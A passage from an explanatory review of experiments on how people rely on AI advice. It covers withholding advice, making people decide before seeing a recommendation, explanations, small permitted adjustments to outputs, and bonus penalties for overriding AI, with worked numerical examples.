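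The group that always received advice had also read a favourable description of its system. That description alone probably didn't cause the result, because among experts whose first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the system first withheld any.

Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention relieved experts of some of the effort of comparing the advice with their own opinions. The experts did report less mental burden, but this accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of a total rise of about 15, leaving most of the effect unexplained. Participants reported their burden after making all the decisions, so the study can't establish that the lower burden caused them to accept more advice.

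Abstention may have prevented a decline rather than made experts more receptive. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always received advice and rose from 61% to 67% in the group with abstention. The fall is only weak evidence that experts grow tired of advice (p = 0.08). The last two decisions also came from a separate set of scenarios, which may have been harder. Harder scenarios would have affected both groups, so they are less of a problem for the comparison between them.

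Withholding good advice also lowered accuracy among people who did not rate themselves as experts. Over the last six decisions, they got about 5.5 right with constant advice and 5.1 with some of it withheld. Self-rated experts got about 5.0 right in both groups, because their better results at the end roughly made up for the advice they had missed. A system that withheld mainly doubtful advice would reduce accuracy less and might prevent some errors. The experiment can't show whether withholding advice helps people catch wrong recommendations, because every recommendation was right.

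An organisation that looked only at the average effect of abstention across all its staff could see no change and conclude that abstention had no effect. It would do better to measure the effect separately for confident and less confident staff, and to count correct decisions as well as accepted recommendations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice. For example, an insurance clerk might have to enter her own decision before the recommendation appears. This is meant to help her notice when the recommendation is wrong.

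In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three interface designs for presenting AI advice. Participants chose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for it to appear, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants over-relied on the advice less than those who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some wrong recommendations.

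People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. The low ratings are a problem for organisations because approvers who dislike a forcing step may look for a way around it. For example, a clerk who has to enter a first decision could type the same one every time and wait for the recommendation.

The added time depends on the design. A clerk handling 500 cases a day would spend more than four hours waiting if each case began with a compulsory 30-second wait. In the abstention experiment, where everyone answered before seeing the advice, people took about 50 seconds to reach a first answer and usually another 40 to 50 after the advice appeared. Some of the first 50 seconds went on reading the question, which they would have needed to do anyway.

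Even if a forcing step reduces over-reliance, it may make decisions worse. Suppose a clerk disagrees with a system in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 70 of them. If she follows the system in 90% of the cases where it is right and 90% of the cases where it is wrong, she accepts 63 right recommendations and 27 wrong ones. She also rejects three wrong ones, so she makes 66 correct decisions.

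If a forcing step makes her follow only 70% of recommendations, without helping her tell right recommendations from wrong ones, she accepts 21 wrong ones instead of 27. But she also accepts only 49 right ones, so her correct decisions fall to 58. If the step instead helped her reject 15 of the wrong recommendations while still accepting 63 right ones, she would make 78 correct decisions.

Experiments with language models have found this kind of selective improvement hard to achieve. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer logic questions or estimate numbers from images. Participants answered first, read advice from a language model and then answered again. The researchers added a warning, highlighted uncertain parts of the advice, or presented the reasoning without the answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people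 better at choosing when to rely on the advice. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

Everyone in that experiment decided first, so it tested the effect of other changes, not of deciding first. The 2026 abstention study has the same limitation, but it shows that people can still follow a language model after giving their own answer. Participants who didn't consider themselves experts and always received advice switched to the model's recommendation 73% of the time. In that case, switching never made their answer worse.

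A first answer can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after advice from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice did not help the weaker players catch up, partly because they tended to lose more than stronger players by sticking to their first evaluations when they received it. The advice came from people rather than AI. Everyone also gave a first evaluation, so the experiment does not show how much giving one contributed to players' reluctance to revise.

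Overconfidence may partly explain why people underuse AI advice. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An approver may therefore underuse good advice in one case and skip her own checking in another.

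Buçinca and colleagues tested letting people ask for advice as one of their forcing designs to reduce over-reliance. But *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–AI Teams*, which reports four experiments on facial recognition and hiring with about 1,100 participants, found that people were more likely to accept AI advice they had chosen to receive. People who ask for help may already be unsure of their answers, and asking may also make them feel more in control. Higher acceptance is useful when the advice is good, but approvers may also be more likely to follow bad advice if they asked for it.

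Organisations can limit the burden of cognitive forcing by using it only where approvers are likely to catch errors. An insurer might require clerks to make their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation on unusual claims, for which they have the full file, but not on routine claims that the system almost always gets right.

### Explanations that make errors easier to see

Many systems explain their recommendations so that approvers can judge them, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

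Contradictions help because a reader can notice this sign of an error without knowing the answer. Sources help only if someone can use them to check the claim. For example, a loan officer could check "income too low" against a payslip in the file, but would struggle to check "unfavourable overall profile".

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people across five studies solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. They weighed the effort of checking the advice against its benefits. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. Explanations helped most with difficult mazes, since people could easily solve simple ones themselves. The reward for a correct answer also affected over-reliance.

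Suppose, for example, that an accountant's time is worth 1 euro a minute and she values finding an error in a recommended budget at 40 euros. If 10% of budgets contain an error, a check is worth 4 euros on average. Recalculating the budget would take ten minutes and cost 10 euros, so she accepts it without checking it. If the explanation highlights the formula behind each total and she can check them in two minutes, the check costs 2 euros and is worth doing. Adding three more pages of reasons might take her back to ten minutes.

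The same idea fits the behaviour of the security analysts, who started using the Companion regularly after it added screenshots of its sources. It also suggests that organisations should judge an explanation by the errors it helps people find, since users may prefer a fluent explanation even if it gives them nothing to check.

An experiment also needs to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) does this with chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. Learners saw recommended moves with no explanation, a "placebic" explanation or an actionable one, and then took a test of what they had learned. A placebic explanation, such as "this is the best move because it improves your position", looks like a reason but contains no useful information. If it raised acceptance as much as a useful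 explanation did, the form of the explanation would be responsible.

### Permission to adjust the result

People may reject a whole model because they dislike some of its recommendations. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its results slightly. Participants forecast students' scores on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or only their own.

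About a third of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, about three-quarters chose it. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them used the model and the limit kept their forecasts close to it.

In a later experiment, letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 2 points worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10. People seem to have wanted some control over the result without needing much. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

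Counting how often managers follow recommendations would not capture this improvement. If a manager changes a recommended price of 45 euros to 46, the change is recorded only as an override, so organisations that allow small adjustments should also use a measure such as the weight of advice.

A limit on how far managers can change a recommendation also restricts useful corrections. Suppose the system recommends a price of 45 euros for a coat, and the manager can change it by no more than 2 euros. She can reach the best price if it is 47. But if the system has mistaken a winter coat for a raincoat and the best price is 60, her price will be at least 13 euros too low. She needs a separate way to report serious errors, perhaps by giving a reason that a colleague checks.

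Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion*. People again used the algorithm more if they could change its output, but letting them influence its inputs had a much smaller effect.

In the experiment on performance ratings, by contrast, managers became more willing to use a low rating when they could change the algorithm's weights, but not when they could change its final score. One possible reason is that managers have to justify a low rating to the employee, whereas forecasters don't have to explain a predicted score to the student. Setting the weights herself could help a manager explain the rating in a way that moving it from 60 to 62 would not.

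Letting people adjust the advice is most promising when it is usually better than their own judgement and they reject it because they want some control. If they reject it because they have found a real fault, being able to make a small adjustment may only lead them to accept a slightly less faulty result.

### Smaller bonuses for people who depart from advice

An organisation can design an interface that encourages people to think for themselves but still discourage them from doing so through their pay. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, including Mirko Kremer. Managers in the experiment set bonuses for people who made decisions with AI advice.

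Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who used their own judgement instead of following the AI's advice, even when these people had worked harder and made a better decision. The researchers concluded that fear of this punishment leads employees to ignore their own expertise and rely too much on AI. The press report does not give the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, so it supports the direction of the effect but not an estimate of its size.

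Managers may see departing from advice as an avoidable risk, since following the system is easy to defend. They may also find it hard to judge the reasons behind an override. The Polish job-centre clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors for changing a profile were in a similar position. An experiment could help separate these explanations by telling only some managers exactly how good each decision was.

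A simple calculation shows how even a modest penalty can change behaviour. Suppose an employee earns a bonus *B* for a correct yes-or-no decision but loses *c* whenever she overrides the system. She disagrees with a recommendation and thinks her own answer has a probability *q* of being right. She expects more money from overriding only if

*qB* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or *q* > ½ + *c*/(2*B*)

If *B* is 100 euros and *c* is 30, she will override the recommendation only if she is more than 65% sure that it is wrong. If she is 60% sure, she will accept it, although she would override it without the penalty.

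The penalty also gives her less reason to check. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and a thorough check always reveals the correct answer. If she accepts every recommendation, she earns an average of 80 euros per decision. If she checks, she earns 100 euros without the penalty but an average of 94 with it, because she overrides one recommendation in five. The penalty thus reduces the value of checking from 20 euros to 14. If the effort of checking is as bad to her as losing 17 euros, she will check without the penalty but not with it.

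An employer that rewards staff for following AI advice might see higher adherence as proof that they trust the system. It would also be less likely to discover the system's errors, because the employees who could have caught them would have stopped looking. To avoid this, managers could base bonuses on the quality of many decisions, regardless of whether each one matched the advice. They would still need a fair way to judge quality, since one good outcome can be luck.

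Even without the penalty, some overrides would be unwise. Dell'Acqua paid recruiters extra for accuracy, and many still rejected good recommendations. An employer may therefore have good reason to discourage overrides in cases where its staff usually do worse than the system. It should tell staff which cases these are, so that they can still use their judgement in others.

### When higher adherence improves decisions

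A feature that raises adherence improves decisions only if the recommendations that people newly accept are better than their own choices. For yes-or-no decisions, the change in the number of correct decisions is

*n* × (2*w* − 1)

where *n* is the number of extra recommendations that approvers accept despite disagreeing, and *w* is the share of these that are right. Suppose a new interface leads approvers to accept 40 more recommendations out of 1,000. If 75% of the 40 are right, they make 20 more correct decisions. If only 40% are right, they make eight fewer, although adherence rises by the same amount in both cases.

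An organisation therefore needs to know how the advice compares with the approver's own judgement when the two disagree. The table shows which features have evidence on this comparison and which were tested only with good advice.

| Feature | Effect on adherence | Effect on catching wrong advice | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action signals | Helped players make the recommended move | Unknown, because the advice was highly accurate | Less thought at first, then slower decisions without help |
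| Attention signals | None to measure, because there was no recommended move | Unknown | More thought about the critical move |
| Withholding some advice | Rose among self-described experts and may have fallen among others | Unknown, because all the advice was right | Experts reported less mental burden, others no change |
| Cognitive forcing | Reduced acceptance of wrong advice and can also reduce acceptance of right advice | Better, but people still missed errors | More thought or waiting, and lower ratings from users |
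| Explanations | Often rose for both right and wrong advice | Worse if they only persuade, better if they make errors easy to check | Can make checking quicker or add more to read |
| Small adjustments to the output | More people chose to use the model, though they changed some results | Allows small corrections but can block large ones | Adds a decision about whether to adjust |
| Smaller bonuses for departing from advice | Rose, according to the researchers | Worse when employees know better than the system | Less reason to check |
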